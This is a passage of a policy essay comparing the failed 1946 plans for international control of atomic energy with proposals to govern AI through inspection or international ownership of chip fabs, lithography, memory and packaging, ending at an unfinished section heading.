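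On 29 July 1949 the chairman of the UNAEC reported the deadlock to the Security Council in a letter. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August, surprising most American intelligence and military planners. The UNAEC formally existed until January 1952, when the General Assembly dissolved it and gave its work to a new Disarmament Commission.

### How far the Americans wanted a deal

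Zaidi and Dafoe find little firm support for international control among the people who ran American policy. The people who drafted the original plan believed in it, as did many atomic scientists. Others supported it because it was popular, because they expected to be able to blame the Soviet Union if it failed, or because it helped their own department. Byrnes, for example, set up Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic diplomacy in the State Department and away from Congress.

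Truman was interested enough to let a proposal go forward, but by the middle of 1946 he had concluded that concessions were the wrong response to an aggressive Soviet foreign policy. Baruch and his associates thought their plan was the most the United States could safely offer. If Moscow refused it, they preferred no agreement, because the United States would then keep its lead.

That preference depended on faith in the American monopoly on the bomb. Many officials believed that the bomb gave the United States diplomatic leverage and made up for its smaller army. They also expected the monopoly to last for many years, as General Groves had assured them. Because the threat seemed so far off, they considered an arms race less dangerous than the concessions needed to prevent one.

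Secrecy made these beliefs hard to challenge. Groves controlled much of the information about the bomb and could dismiss opponents by pointing out that they had not seen it. Bush and Conant expected the Soviet Union to catch up much sooner, but wartime secrecy rules had limited their chances to say so. Even the armed forces knew little about their own arsenal. In January 1946 military planners drew up a war plan that called for 196 atomic bombs, though the United States had only about seven at the end of that year.

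The American public was also divided. In surveys from September 1945, about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent thought the country could not keep it for long. In a poll the next month, 17 per cent favoured control through the Security Council, while 67 per cent wanted the great powers and other countries to agree never to use atomic bombs in war. Such an agreement was closer to Gromyko's ban than to Baruch's Authority.

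The spy reports of February 1946 then reduced support for cooperation of any kind. Truman had to consider public fears about the "atomic secret", and some scientists became more cautious as rumours spread that a congressional committee would investigate their colleagues at Oak Ridge.

American domestic politics also made agreement harder. Until August 1946, Congress was still deciding whether the military or civilians should run the American atomic programme. Republicans and conservatives who favoured military control tended to side with the military against international control too. Many scientists spent their time lobbying for civilian control, and the historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, thinks this weakened their scrutiny of the Acheson–Lilienthal plan.

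### Three explanations

Baruch probably did not cause the Soviet refusal, though he made it easier to justify. Wallace blamed him. If the main obstacle was Baruch's attack on the veto and his insistence on punishment, a more flexible negotiator with the original plan might have succeeded. Kihss's report gives this some support, calling the veto over punishments "the only major item of divergence". But the same report shows Gromyko demanding an early ban on the bomb, a demand he repeated at length in February. The original plan would have met the same objection, because it too began with a survey of raw materials and did not deal with the American bombs until late in the process.

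There is more evidence for bad faith. Stalin started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union. Holloway warns that the care Stalin and Molotov took over the wording of their 1946 proposals does not show that they wanted an agreement. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". On the American side, the historian Shane Maddock has been cited for the view that Baruch designed his plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy". That seems too strong for a plan taken largely from people who believed in it, but by the second half of 1946 both governments were using the talks mainly for propaganda.

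Gromyko explained Stalin's attitude by saying that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. Each government thus acted in bad faith partly because of what it expected from the other, which leaves open whether two sincere governments could have reached an agreement.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt it, because of a problem that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe in arms control generally. Inspection has to reveal enough to convince one country that the other is not secretly arming, but the same information may help the first country attack. In the late 1940s American military planners knew so little about the Soviet Union that they had great difficulty choosing targets there. A thorough search for uranium mines and atomic plants would have reassured Washington, but it would also have given the American air force a list of targets. Some American generals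 and writers were openly recommending a preventive war then, so the Soviets had reason to fear an attack.

The Americans had a smaller version of the same problem, because an honest count of their bombs would have revealed how few they had. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring scheme that would have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence. This explanation matters most for a chip authority, because its founders could choose a better negotiator than Baruch, but one government might still need inspections that another cannot risk.

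Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Better-informed and better-organised policymaking would probably not have saved the plan, and even if the two sides had signed an agreement, it might soon have broken down. The evidence supports this judgement, although, as Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge, historians have written much less about Soviet policy than about American.

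They can imagine success only in very different circumstances, for example if the two countries had been equal in both conventional and atomic forces, or if their leaders had been far more worried about an arms race. The historian Vladislav Zubok comes closest to thinking a deal was possible. He speculates that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors "might have chosen a more accommodating course toward the United States". Those successors would still have had to decide whether to let foreign surveyors into the country while only the United States had atomic bombs.

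## Whether to own chip plants or only inspect them

International ownership requires acquiring chip plants from their current owners, which inspection does not. Anyone who proposes an international owner therefore needs to show that inspection would not be enough. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants also began with inspection in 1946, but unanimously rejected it as the sole safeguard.

### The case against inspection in 1946

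*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* stresses rivalry between countries above all. Reactor fuel and bomb material are made in largely the same steps, so a treaty that banned only bombs would let each country keep plants that could make bomb material, with only its promise not to build bombs. Its neighbours would doubt that promise, and their fear would give them a reason to start secret weapons work themselves.

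The consultants also thought that inspectors would fall behind the operators they were watching. Inspectors cannot look for a process they have never heard of, and an operator who wanted to cheat would hide the discoveries that made cheating possible. Inspectors would need to know as much as the operators, and the consultants doubted that such experts would take the job. They called the motive the job offered "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task".

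Inspection would also take many people. A single nationally run gaseous diffusion enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to question people of every rank, keep track of scientists and perhaps students, and see industrial secrets. The consultants expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone.

Under exclusive ownership, by contrast, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* treats any unauthorised uranium mine or plutonium reactor, or any interference with one of the Authority's plants, as a "red light" in itself. The consultants still considered inspection vital, and they wanted ownership partly to make the inspectors' task manageable.

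### What nuclear inspectors caught and missed

Governments later tried roughly what the consultants had rejected, which was inspecting plants that states or companies own. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out these inspections. Since 1970 the Non-Proliferation Treaty has required members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards (declarations, measurements and inspections) on all their nuclear material. The nuclear-armed powers do not have the same duty, so this record shows little about how rivals of equal strength would treat inspectors.

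The IAEA manages with far fewer people than the consultants thought necessary. According to NEI Magazine, its inspectors spent just over 14,000 days at nuclear sites worldwide in 2023. Three hundred inspectors working 220 days a year would spend 66,000 days at one plant. The agency also relies on cameras, sensors and seals. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites.

Governments also settled for less certainty than the consultants wanted. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress, examined plants that extract plutonium from used fuel. It found that the agency's accounting methods could not reliably detect the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium a year from a large plant, because every measurement carries some error. Cameras and seals make detection more likely, but nobody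 can say by how much.

Iraq was the worst failure of inspection. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, writes that inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year but saw only the declared areas, little more than a quarter of the site. A safeguards veteran told the American laboratory PNNL that the visits came in April and November, so the inspected buildings could be used for other work in between.

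After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave the International Atomic Energy Agency much stronger powers. Its first inspection team found stripped buildings and burned records. After the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs. The discs were magnets from calutrons, machines that enrich uranium. Iraq then declared nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported.

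This supports the consultants' warning about technical ignorance, although the method the inspectors missed was an old one. They had set out to find centrifuges and missed calutrons, which the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned. People who had worked on the Manhattan Project's calutrons helped to interpret the photographs. An agency that ran modern enrichment plants might have overlooked calutrons too.

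The fear that inspection work would not attract good people has proved less justified. Thorne, who led one of the Iraq missions, reports high morale and a strong sense of challenge, although governments had to lend the specialists in enrichment and weapons. The Office of Technology Assessment worried more about money, because member states had not increased the International Atomic Energy Agency's budget in real terms since 1985, even as its duties multiplied.

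Iraq's secret nuclear programme led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. The IAEA used this kind of access in 2019 and 2020 to find man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites that Iran had tried to clean up. But many countries have not signed the protocol. Energy Jobline (2025) reports that for 31 states without a protocol in force, the agency could vouch in 2024 only for the material they had declared.

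Iran also shows what happens when a host country refuses to admit inspectors. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, but its check of Iran's stock was already overdue by 30 July 2025 (IAEA, 2025). Iran has not let inspectors back into the sites that Israel and the United States bombed that June, as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. It has also not admitted them to an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared in 2025. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) adds that the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. The agency can refer a refusal to the UN Security Council but cannot force entry.

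In Iraq, ownership might have worked better than inspection at restricting the supply of uranium. Some of the hidden uranium came from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, and an Authority that controlled their mines could have refused the sales. The rest was a by-product of Iraqi phosphate fertiliser, the kind of source that Baruch's adviser Hancock had said no country would hand over. But somebody would still have had to find the secret plants. At Isfahan, an international owner would have had its own staff inside. Iran could have expelled them, but that would have been an open seizure, whereas the current dispute is about terms of access.

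Ownership therefore helps most with declared plants. The Office of Technology Assessment thought undeclared plants were probably the more important problem.

### Counting wafers and chips

A secret leading-edge fab would be much harder to build than a secret enrichment plant. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that in 2025 most AI chips came from versions of one TSMC manufacturing process, which probably only two or three plants could run. Only ASML makes EUV machines, so a monitor could also track each one to its destination. The main exception is China's domestic supply chain.

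Chips should also be easier to account for than plutonium. A reprocessing plant handles liquids and powders that inspectors can only measure approximately, whereas a wafer or a chip is a separate object that can carry a serial number. Belfield thinks a basic registry could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

The weak point in monitoring a plant is its yield, the share of chips that work. Suppose a plant starts enough wafers each month for 600,000 AI processors, and 70 per cent of them work. A manager who reported 68 per cent could hide 12,000 good chips a month among the scrap. They might be noticed if they all went to one data centre, since the MIRI draft estimates that intelligence services can probably find sites with as few as around 10,000 chips of the Nvidia H100's power. According to the draft, detection would become quite difficult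 below a hundred. A monitor would have to count the rejected chips and watch them being destroyed. The draft already requires this for broken AI chips, and the rule could be extended to those that fail at the plant.

A monitor would also have to tell AI chips from the phone and computer chips made in the same plants. The draft's commentary says that a chip's function is hard to discern from the outside, but also that AI chips are "easily differentiated" by their large high-bandwidth memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices. These claims are not quite consistent, though they can both be true at different stages of production. Manufacturers add the memory to the processor only during packaging, so an inspector who saw just the wafers would need the design files to identify AI chips. Under the draft, monitors would follow production from the fabrication of memory and processors through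 testing and packaging to final assembly.

Inspectors would have to work well inside the plant. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could stay at the gates of former missile factories and weigh or sometimes X-ray the larger vehicles that left. Missiles are big enough for this to work, but a tray of AI processors could leave in a lorry full of phone chips. Manufacturers would object to closer inspection. Belfield notes that in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the ban on biological weapons because they feared for their trade secrets. International ownership would not calm such fears, because the owner's multinational staff would learn far more about the manufacturing process than inspectors who count the plant's output.

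Inspectors at a chip plant would need to know less than the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants demanded of nuclear inspectors. They could count chips without being able to make them, though they would have to keep updating the definition of an AI chip.

The argument from rivalry applies least well to fabs, because the dangerous activity takes place in data centres. Countries could still compete there, whether their chips came from an internationally owned fab or an inspected one. The "red light" does not strictly require international ownership either. The MIRI draft would halt AI chip production wherever monitoring was not in place, so making such chips unmonitored would break the treaty whatever their intended use.

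### What the AI proposals would own

Most proposals for international control of AI stop well short of owning fabs. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) suggests a framework led by the United States and its democratic allies. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence* (Guerreschi, 2024) calls for a "Baruch Plan for AI". *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) compares several regimes, of which an International Monopoly goes furthest. The table orders these and the MIRI draft from least to most international.

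| Proposal | What would happen jointly | What an international body would own |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Members agree safety standards, enforce them at home, share AI's benefits and keep chips from non-members | Nothing |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Members track advanced chips and refuse large exports to countries without certified AI regulation | Nothing |
| MIRI draft | A technical body monitors chip production and use, and members may cap output | No plants or chips |
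| Baruch Plan for AI | A treaty organisation sets up a safety institute and a joint AI laboratory | A stake in the laboratory |
| International Monopoly | One body holds what anyone needs to build the most advanced AI | Computing power, and possibly control of the chip supply chain |

O'Keefe leaves regulation to national governments because of sovereignty. An international body that states would trust to regulate their AI industries directly "currently seems out of reach", so the central organisation would set standards and check compliance through inspections and peer reviews. Countries that broke the rules could lose access to chips. O'Keefe concedes that the arrangement works best when private companies build most frontier AI, since governments may be lenient with their national champions and even more lenient with their own projects. The consultants made the same point about rivalry,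 and the framework does not really solve the problem.

Belfield wants to build on the existing American export controls on advanced chips. Members would begin with the registry, add audits and a record of each chip's custody, then require security features in the chips, and finally withhold chips from countries outside the system. Belfield expects the threat of withholding chips to work because advanced chips are hard to stockpile. They go out of date in years or even months, so companies that want to compete must keep buying. The threat would probably take effect more slowly than that, since Epoch AI estimates that leading chips are typically used to train frontier models for nearly four years. Belfield also expects the agency that certifies countries to consist of American allies, probably without China, so the agreement would control supply to a rival without reassuring it.

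The MIRI researchers want China and the United States to jointly lead a coalition that would halt the development of superintelligence. Their draft would let private owners keep both chip plants and data centres because it relies on monitoring what the chips do. Monitoring would be continuous for any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. It could combine inspectors with cameras, power measurements and features built into the chips, and sensitive sites might give inspectors less physical access. The draft allows chip production to continue so that people can keep using existing AI systems, with a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback if monitoring proves infeasible.

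This makes the plan depend heavily on monitoring data centres. The researchers warn that the longer AI advances before an agreement, the harder it becomes to check that chips are doing only permitted work, and that checking might become impossible. AI has advanced a good deal since they wrote in 2025. If they are right, controlling how many chips exist would matter more than their plan assumes.

Guerreschi borrows Baruch's name but leaves out Baruch's central idea, international control of production. As few as seven countries would call a constituent assembly, with votes weighted by wealth, population and power. Neither the United States nor China could join without the other. The assembly's mandate would include a public-private AI laboratory. The plan uses chip plants as bargaining power. If Taiwan, Germany and the Netherlands joined early, their place in the supply chain would give the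 superpowers a reason to follow. This would work only if those countries were willing to use their position against their most important customers.

Of the regimes Emery-Xu and colleagues consider, only the International Monopoly might extend to the chip plants themselves. They take it seriously because they find no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They argue that a monopoly would need less invasive monitoring than limits on each country's AI work, though it might reduce national sovereignty. But non-proliferation has the stronger precedent, and they do not recommend a monopoly, concluding that it is too soon to tell which regime is most feasible.

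Their claim about monitoring depends on whether the international body keeps the accelerators it makes. If it kept them and ran everyone's largest computing jobs itself, nobody would need to inspect national training runs. If it delivered them to national data centres, most of that inspection would still be necessary.

### When an owner could do more than an inspector

If the aim is only to know how many AI chips exist and where they go, inspecting a few plants would probably be enough. Ownership is more useful when someone must make decisions that a treaty cannot spell out in advance. If a treaty caps annual output, as the MIRI draft allows, inspectors can check compliance, but they cannot decide which customer comes first in a shortage or redesign next year's chip to include hardware controls. An owner could do both if it also had authority over the designs, which today mostly belong to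 companies such as Nvidia.

Ownership could also help if the main fear is that a country will build up capacity lawfully and then withdraw from the agreement. Inspection cannot prevent this. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that safeguards cannot stop a state from stockpiling bomb material in a civil programme and then withdrawing. The MIRI draft raises the same concern about a country that joins, acquires a chip industry and leaves, so it would require every member of the governing council to consent before anyone transferred chipmaking equipment. An international owner could refuse to build the plant, or staff it so that the host could not easily run it alone. Legal ownership would add very little if the host's own engineers ran everything.

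International ownership also has an advantage over inspection when a plant's records may be false. A manager has a motive to report a yield two percentage points below the true figure only if someone in his country wants the unreported chips. International managers would have less reason to do this, although their staff would still be citizens of particular countries and could be bribed or threatened.

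All of this assumes that the authority owns every plant able to make comparable chips. If it owned TSMC's fabs while China kept its own, it would still need inspectors in China, and Chinese production would be no more of a "red light" than it is now.

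## Which stage of the chip supply chain to own

The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants started with uranium because nobody could make a bomb or run a reactor without it. They thought complete control of uranium would take care of raw materials, but *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* adds thorium as a precaution. If some uranium escaped the controls, a country could use it with thorium to make more bomb material. The consultants wanted these arrangements to hold for "the next decade or two" and expected that later planners could add other materials.

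*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls uranium the "linchpin" of atomic power and gives AI chips similar weight today. The comparison works for export controls, which deal with finished chips, but it is less useful to an owner, who has to choose which of the industries that make chips to own.

Uranium suited the planners for five reasons, which can serve as tests for a stage of chipmaking. It was indispensable, rich deposits seemed to exist in few places, large-scale mining was hard to hide, nobody could create a new source, and few other industries needed the metal. The first test matters more than the last, because owning a stage that AI chips can do without gives no control. If the stage also serves phones and cars, the owner still has control but must supply those industries too.

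### Seven stages compared

| Stage | Indispensable? | Who does it | Hard to hide? | Slow to copy? | What else it would capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mining, as seen in 1946 | Yes | Few regions with rich ore | Mostly | Impossible to copy | Very little |
| Raw silicon and blank wafers | Yes | Quartz is everywhere, but few firms make most wafers | No | Wafers only | Nearly all electronics |
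| EUV machines and their optics | For the newest processes | One machine maker, one optics maker | Yes | Very slow | All leading-edge chips |
| Chip design | Yes | Nvidia leads several others | No | Moderately | Little |
| Leading-edge logic fabs | For the best chips | Mostly TSMC | Yes | Very slow | Phone, computer and server processors |
| High-bandwidth memory | For most current designs | Three firms | Yes | Slow | Ordinary memory from the same plants |
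| Advanced packaging | For most current designs | Mostly TSMC | Partly | Faster than fabs | Little |
| Data centres | Yes, to use the chips | Many owners in many countries | Only large ones | No | Much of cloud computing |

Akimitsu measures how concentrated these markets are with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and a market with ten equal suppliers scores 1,000. American competition agencies consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. EUV lithography scores 10,000, advanced packaging 8,100, high-bandwidth memory 4,174 and cloud computing 1,410. The index is a good guide to how many firms an authority would have to take over, but it does not measure how soon a new firm could replace them.

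Raw silicon is the easiest stage to rule out. Producers smelt it from quartz, one of the most common minerals in the earth's crust, and the 1946 problem would have been much harder if atomic energy had relied on a material as common as clay. Blank wafers come from fewer places. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) names Shin-Etsu and SUMCO as major suppliers, and other Japanese firms are important suppliers of the light-sensitive coatings. But these firms supply makers of every kind of chip, and AI accounts for only a small part of their sales.

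Chip design is also a poor candidate, because owning Nvidia would not stop others from designing chips. Nvidia's position is strong, partly because so many developers use its software, but Google and Amazon have designed successful accelerators of their own. A design is also information, which an engineer can copy or take to another company.

The case for owning data centres is stronger, since the dangerous activity takes place there, but they are hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that Epoch AI has located the facilities that house only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch was looking only for large sites, so a determined search would find more. Epoch also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that owned them. But hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner, and satellites may miss sites that draw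 less than about 10 megawatts.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly concludes that, for inspections between countries, tracking chips from the plants that make them is likely to be more useful than watching data centres. Watching data centres might be enough for domestic regulation, but a government that wanted to cheat on a treaty could build secret ones or spread its training across several sites. This leaves lithography, fabs, memory and packaging as serious candidates for ownership.

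### How many wafers AI chips use

Fabs count their output in wafers, so the burden of owning them depends on how many wafers go into AI chips. For a round wafer of diameter *d* and a die (a single chip cut from it) of area *S*, a standard approximation is:

dies per wafer = π*d*² / 4*S* − π*d* / √(2*S*)

The formula divides the wafer's area by the die's and then subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. Nvidia's H100 die is 814 square millimetres, so a 300-millimetre wafer holds 86.8 minus 23.4, or about 63 dies. If 70 per cent of them work, each wafer yields about 44 good dies, and making a million H100s takes about 22,700 wafers.

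Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin accelerators each join two large dies. If each die is about the same size as the H100's, a million accelerators need two million good dies, or about 45,400 wafers. Packaging failures also waste good dies, and if 5 per cent of units fail at that stage, the total rises to about 47,700 wafers. The assumed die yield matters more. Epoch AI puts typical yields for advanced dies at 50 to 85 per cent, and across that range the total before packaging losses falls from 63,500 wafers to 37,300.

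This is a small part of world production. TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) reports that TSMC could reach 180,000 wafers a month on its 3-nanometre (3 nm) process by early in the fourth quarter of 2026, and was on track for nearly 100,000 a month on its 2 nm process by the end of the year. (The nanometre figures are names for manufacturing generations, and lower numbers are newer.) At 180,000 wafers a month, TSMC would need about eight days to make the processors for a million two-die accelerators.

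The real number of wafers is probably higher. SemiAnalysis estimates that a quarter of the 437,000 3 nm wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 could instead make about 0.7 million Rubins. That comes to 156,000 wafers per million accelerators, more than three times the simple count. The difference may be due partly to the central processors and network switches that a Rubin system also needs, which TSMC makes on the same process, and partly to lower yields. Even so, a million Rubins would take less than a month of TSMC's 3 nm output.

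An owner of leading-edge fabs in 2025 would therefore also have made a great many chips that were not for AI. Two estimates by Epoch AI put the four largest American AI chip designers' share of the world's 3 nm and 5 nm wafers that year at about 10 and 12 per cent. Apple probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four combined.

The proportions changed quickly in 2026, when the main accelerator families moved to 3 nm. SemiAnalysis expected AI chips, including the central processors and network chips used with accelerators, to make up just under 60 per cent of 3 nm output in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027.

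The rest is still a large industry. If a phone processor measures about 100 square millimetres, a wafer holds about 640 of them. At a 70 per cent yield, the 437,000 smartphone wafers would supply nearly 200 million phones, and the number may be higher because small dies usually have better yields than large ones. An authority that took over these fabs would have to decide how many wafers Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek received.

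Waiting for the phone makers to leave would help only temporarily. Part of the increase to 86 per cent comes from phone makers moving to 2 nm, and AMD already uses 2 nm for the main compute dies of its MI400 accelerator. An authority that followed AI chips to the next process would soon have the phone makers as customers again.

### The case for owning fabs

Leading-edge fabs come closest to the role uranium played in the 1946 plans. Every advanced AI processor is made in one, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* counts fewer than 20 that are necessary for AI chip production. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a fab capable of making frontier AI chips today would be too large and complex to keep secret. Others could also verify that an owner had shut a fab, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests doing so with satellite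 images and electricity monitoring.

Fabs are also slow to copy. They cost tens of billions of dollars, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* stresses the know-how that operators need to reach an economic yield. Even TSMC, which has money, experience and waiting customers, cannot expand fast enough to meet demand. SemiAnalysis attributes this to a shortage of cleanroom space, which TSMC must build before it can install more machines. It expects supply to fall short of demand for two years.

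The owner of a fab could also control production in the most detail. Unlike a lithography supplier, it could see every design, count every wafer, and move production from accelerators to phone chips without closing the plant.

But foundries depend on foreign equipment and materials, and equipment makers depend on specialised components from several countries, as *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out. An authority that owned TSMC's fabs would still need ASML to sell it machines and the Dutch government to allow their export. The 1946 Authority would have depended less on outside suppliers and governments, because it would have owned everything from the mine to the finished bomb material.

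### Making do with older processes

An authority would also have to decide which fabs count as leading-edge, and the newest processes alone are too narrow a category. If it owned only the 2 nm and 3 nm fabs, it would miss Nvidia's Blackwell processors, which TSMC makes on a version of its 5 nm process. SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwells than Rubins in 2026. In the second quarter of that year, 5 nm brought in 33 per cent of TSMC's (2026) wafer revenue, against 30 per cent for 3 nm and 3 per cent for 2 nm.

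Moving back to 5 nm would not close the gap entirely. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, a leading accelerator of 2020, on a 7 nm process that did not use EUV machines. By Nvidia's specifications, the B200, a Blackwell accelerator, does about 7.2 times as many calculations per second as an A100 in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Someone without access to newer fabs could try to make up the difference by using a larger number of older chips. The table compares what it would take to match a million B200s, assuming a 70 per cent yield and leaving out packaging losses.

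| | B200 (5 nm family) | A100 (7 nm) |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 1 million | 7.2 million |
| Wafers | about 45,400 | about 166,000 |
| Power drawn by the accelerators | about 1 gigawatt | about 2.9 gigawatts |
| High-bandwidth memory | 192 million gigabytes | at least 288 million gigabytes |

The A100's power figure assumes 400 watts per chip, and its memory figure uses the smaller, 40-gigabyte version. The comparison understates the advantage of newer accelerators. They can also calculate with shorter numbers, which widens the gap, and 7.2 million processors need far more cabling and spend more time exchanging data than one million do.

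A government that believed its security was at stake could still afford three times the electricity and nearly four times the wafers, though these would seriously handicap a company competing on price. The capacity exists, since TSMC's 7 nm process still brought in 11 per cent of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The authority would therefore have to own or closely inspect 7 nm fabs too, and these make even more chips unrelated to AI.

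The threshold would also have to move over time. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that as dangerous capabilities come to require less computing power, smaller and simpler fabs will be enough, and someone might build one in secret. They expect hidden data centres to become a problem first, because a data centre of the same capability would be smaller than the fab. The 1946 consultants worried similarly about enrichment plants, but they could fall back on control of uranium, which every enrichment plant needs. A chip authority could get closest to that protection by controlling high-bandwidth memory, because replacing new accelerators with old ones takes more of it, as the table shows.

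### Owning only the lithography supplier

Buying ASML would be a much smaller undertaking than buying the fabs, because the authority would acquire one equipment company and would not have to run chip plants or allocate phone processors. It could then decide who can build a new leading-edge fab. ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, and their mirrors also come from a single company, Carl Zeiss SMT of Germany.

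*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) ranks control of chipmaking equipment and materials as the most upstream point for enforcing limits on AI. It compares this control to restrictions on enrichment technology and notes that export controls on EUV machines are already in force. Those controls are a reason to doubt that ownership is necessary, because the Dutch government can refuse ASML an export licence without owning any part of the company. International ownership would change who decides, which would matter mainly to countries that do not trust the Netherlands and the United States to do so.

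An authority that owned only the equipment maker would also have little control over chip production at first, because the machines ASML has already delivered can go on printing chips for years. The authority could stop supplying spare parts and engineers, but that would hurt every customer of the fab, including the phone makers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes stricter rules for equipment than for chips because a fab can keep producing for many years after it receives its machines.

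The authority also would not know what the machines printed. A fab can use the same EUV machine to make AI accelerators and phone processors, and memory makers use EUV machines too. Capping the number of machines would therefore limit the output of all advanced chips together. If AI companies paid more than phone companies, as they do now, they could buy a larger share of that output, and AI chip production would grow without any new machines.

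A chipmaker can use older equipment to get round this control too. SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes processors for Huawei, prints 7 nm chips with the previous type of lithography machine by exposing the finest layers several times, though this costs more and lowers the yield. ASML also dominates the market for these older machines, but Nikon of Japan makes them too, and Chinese fabs already have many of them.

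### Owning memory and packaging

High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging have a great advantage over fabs because nearly all their output goes to AI. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American chip designers used about 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025 and 87 per cent of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity. An authority that owned these two stages could control the supply of AI accelerators without also controlling the supply of phone processors.

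It would also hold most of the accelerator's component value. Epoch AI estimates that the components of the four designers' chips cost $52.1 billion in 2025, including $31.5 billion for memory, $8.3 billion for packaging and $7.0 billion for the processors themselves. But an input's price matters little for control. As Akimitsu argues, a chokepoint is a threat because the supply might stop, and a cheap part that nobody else makes can hold up production as well as an expensive one.

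Packaging is too easy to replace to be the only stage an authority owns. TSMC expanded its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's combined output of 3 nm and 5 nm wafers grew only about 2.3 times between early 2024 and late 2025. Other companies can also package chips. Nvidia turned to the American firm Amkor to package H200 accelerators meant for China, and Google and Amazon have begun to adopt a packaging method from Intel. If an international body took over TSMC's packaging plants and limited their output, customers would have a strong reason to pay these competitors to expand.

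High-bandwidth memory is harder to replace, but it is less separate from the rest of the electronics industry than the 90 per cent figure suggests. Its makers stack chips of DRAM, the working memory in ordinary computers, and produce both from the same kind of wafers. Going by SemiAnalysis's figures, high-bandwidth memory makes up nearly 9 per cent of all DRAM demanded in 2026, measured in bits. Because it takes three to four times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, it probably uses about a quarter of the wafers. An authority that bought the memory plants would therefore mostly make memory for laptops and servers. It could buy only the stacking lines, but then the memory companies could build others nearby.

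Memory is also easy to store. American export controls on high-bandwidth memory took effect at the end of December 2024, and Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to Chinese companies that month. Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator uses four stacks, so the shipment would be enough for about 1.75 million accelerators. A government that expected an international takeover could also stockpile memory beforehand.

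Some designers avoid high-bandwidth memory. The American company Groq built its first processor on an old 14 nm process and put all the memory on the chip, so it didn't need advanced packaging either. Each chip holds so little data that a large model has to be spread across hundreds of them. The design suits running models better than training them, so it is at most a partial substitute for chips with high-bandwidth memory.

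### Choosing one stage and a backup

The stage holding up production now is a poor choice on that ground alone, because the main constraint can change within a year. The four designers used 99 per cent of advanced packaging capacity in early 2025, but by the end of that year they were using 84 per cent of packaging and 97 per cent of high-bandwidth memory. In March 2026 SemiAnalysis considered 3 nm wafers the main constraint and thought packaging was easing, although TrendForce (2026) reported a month later that the packaging shortage had persisted and spread to production equipment and materials. A shortage shows where companies invested too little, and they usually respond by building more, so a stage is a lasting chokepoint only if they cannot build their way around it.

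By that standard, leading-edge fabs are the best single stage for an international body to own. The strongest objection is that AI used only about a tenth of their output in 2025, but this objection is weakening as AI chips take over the 3 nm lines. Lithography is even more concentrated, but owning it gives too little control over what existing fabs make. Packaging would be the cheapest stage to take over, but also the quickest for others to rebuild.

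High-bandwidth memory could then serve as a check on whatever escaped the main control, as thorium did in 1946. The authority would not need to own the memory plants, because three companies make almost all of this memory and inspectors could count the stacks and ask where they went. A country building many accelerators on older processes would have to obtain more memory than its declared chip output could explain, unless it had stockpiled memory before inspections began.

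## How long chip production will stay concentrated enough to take over

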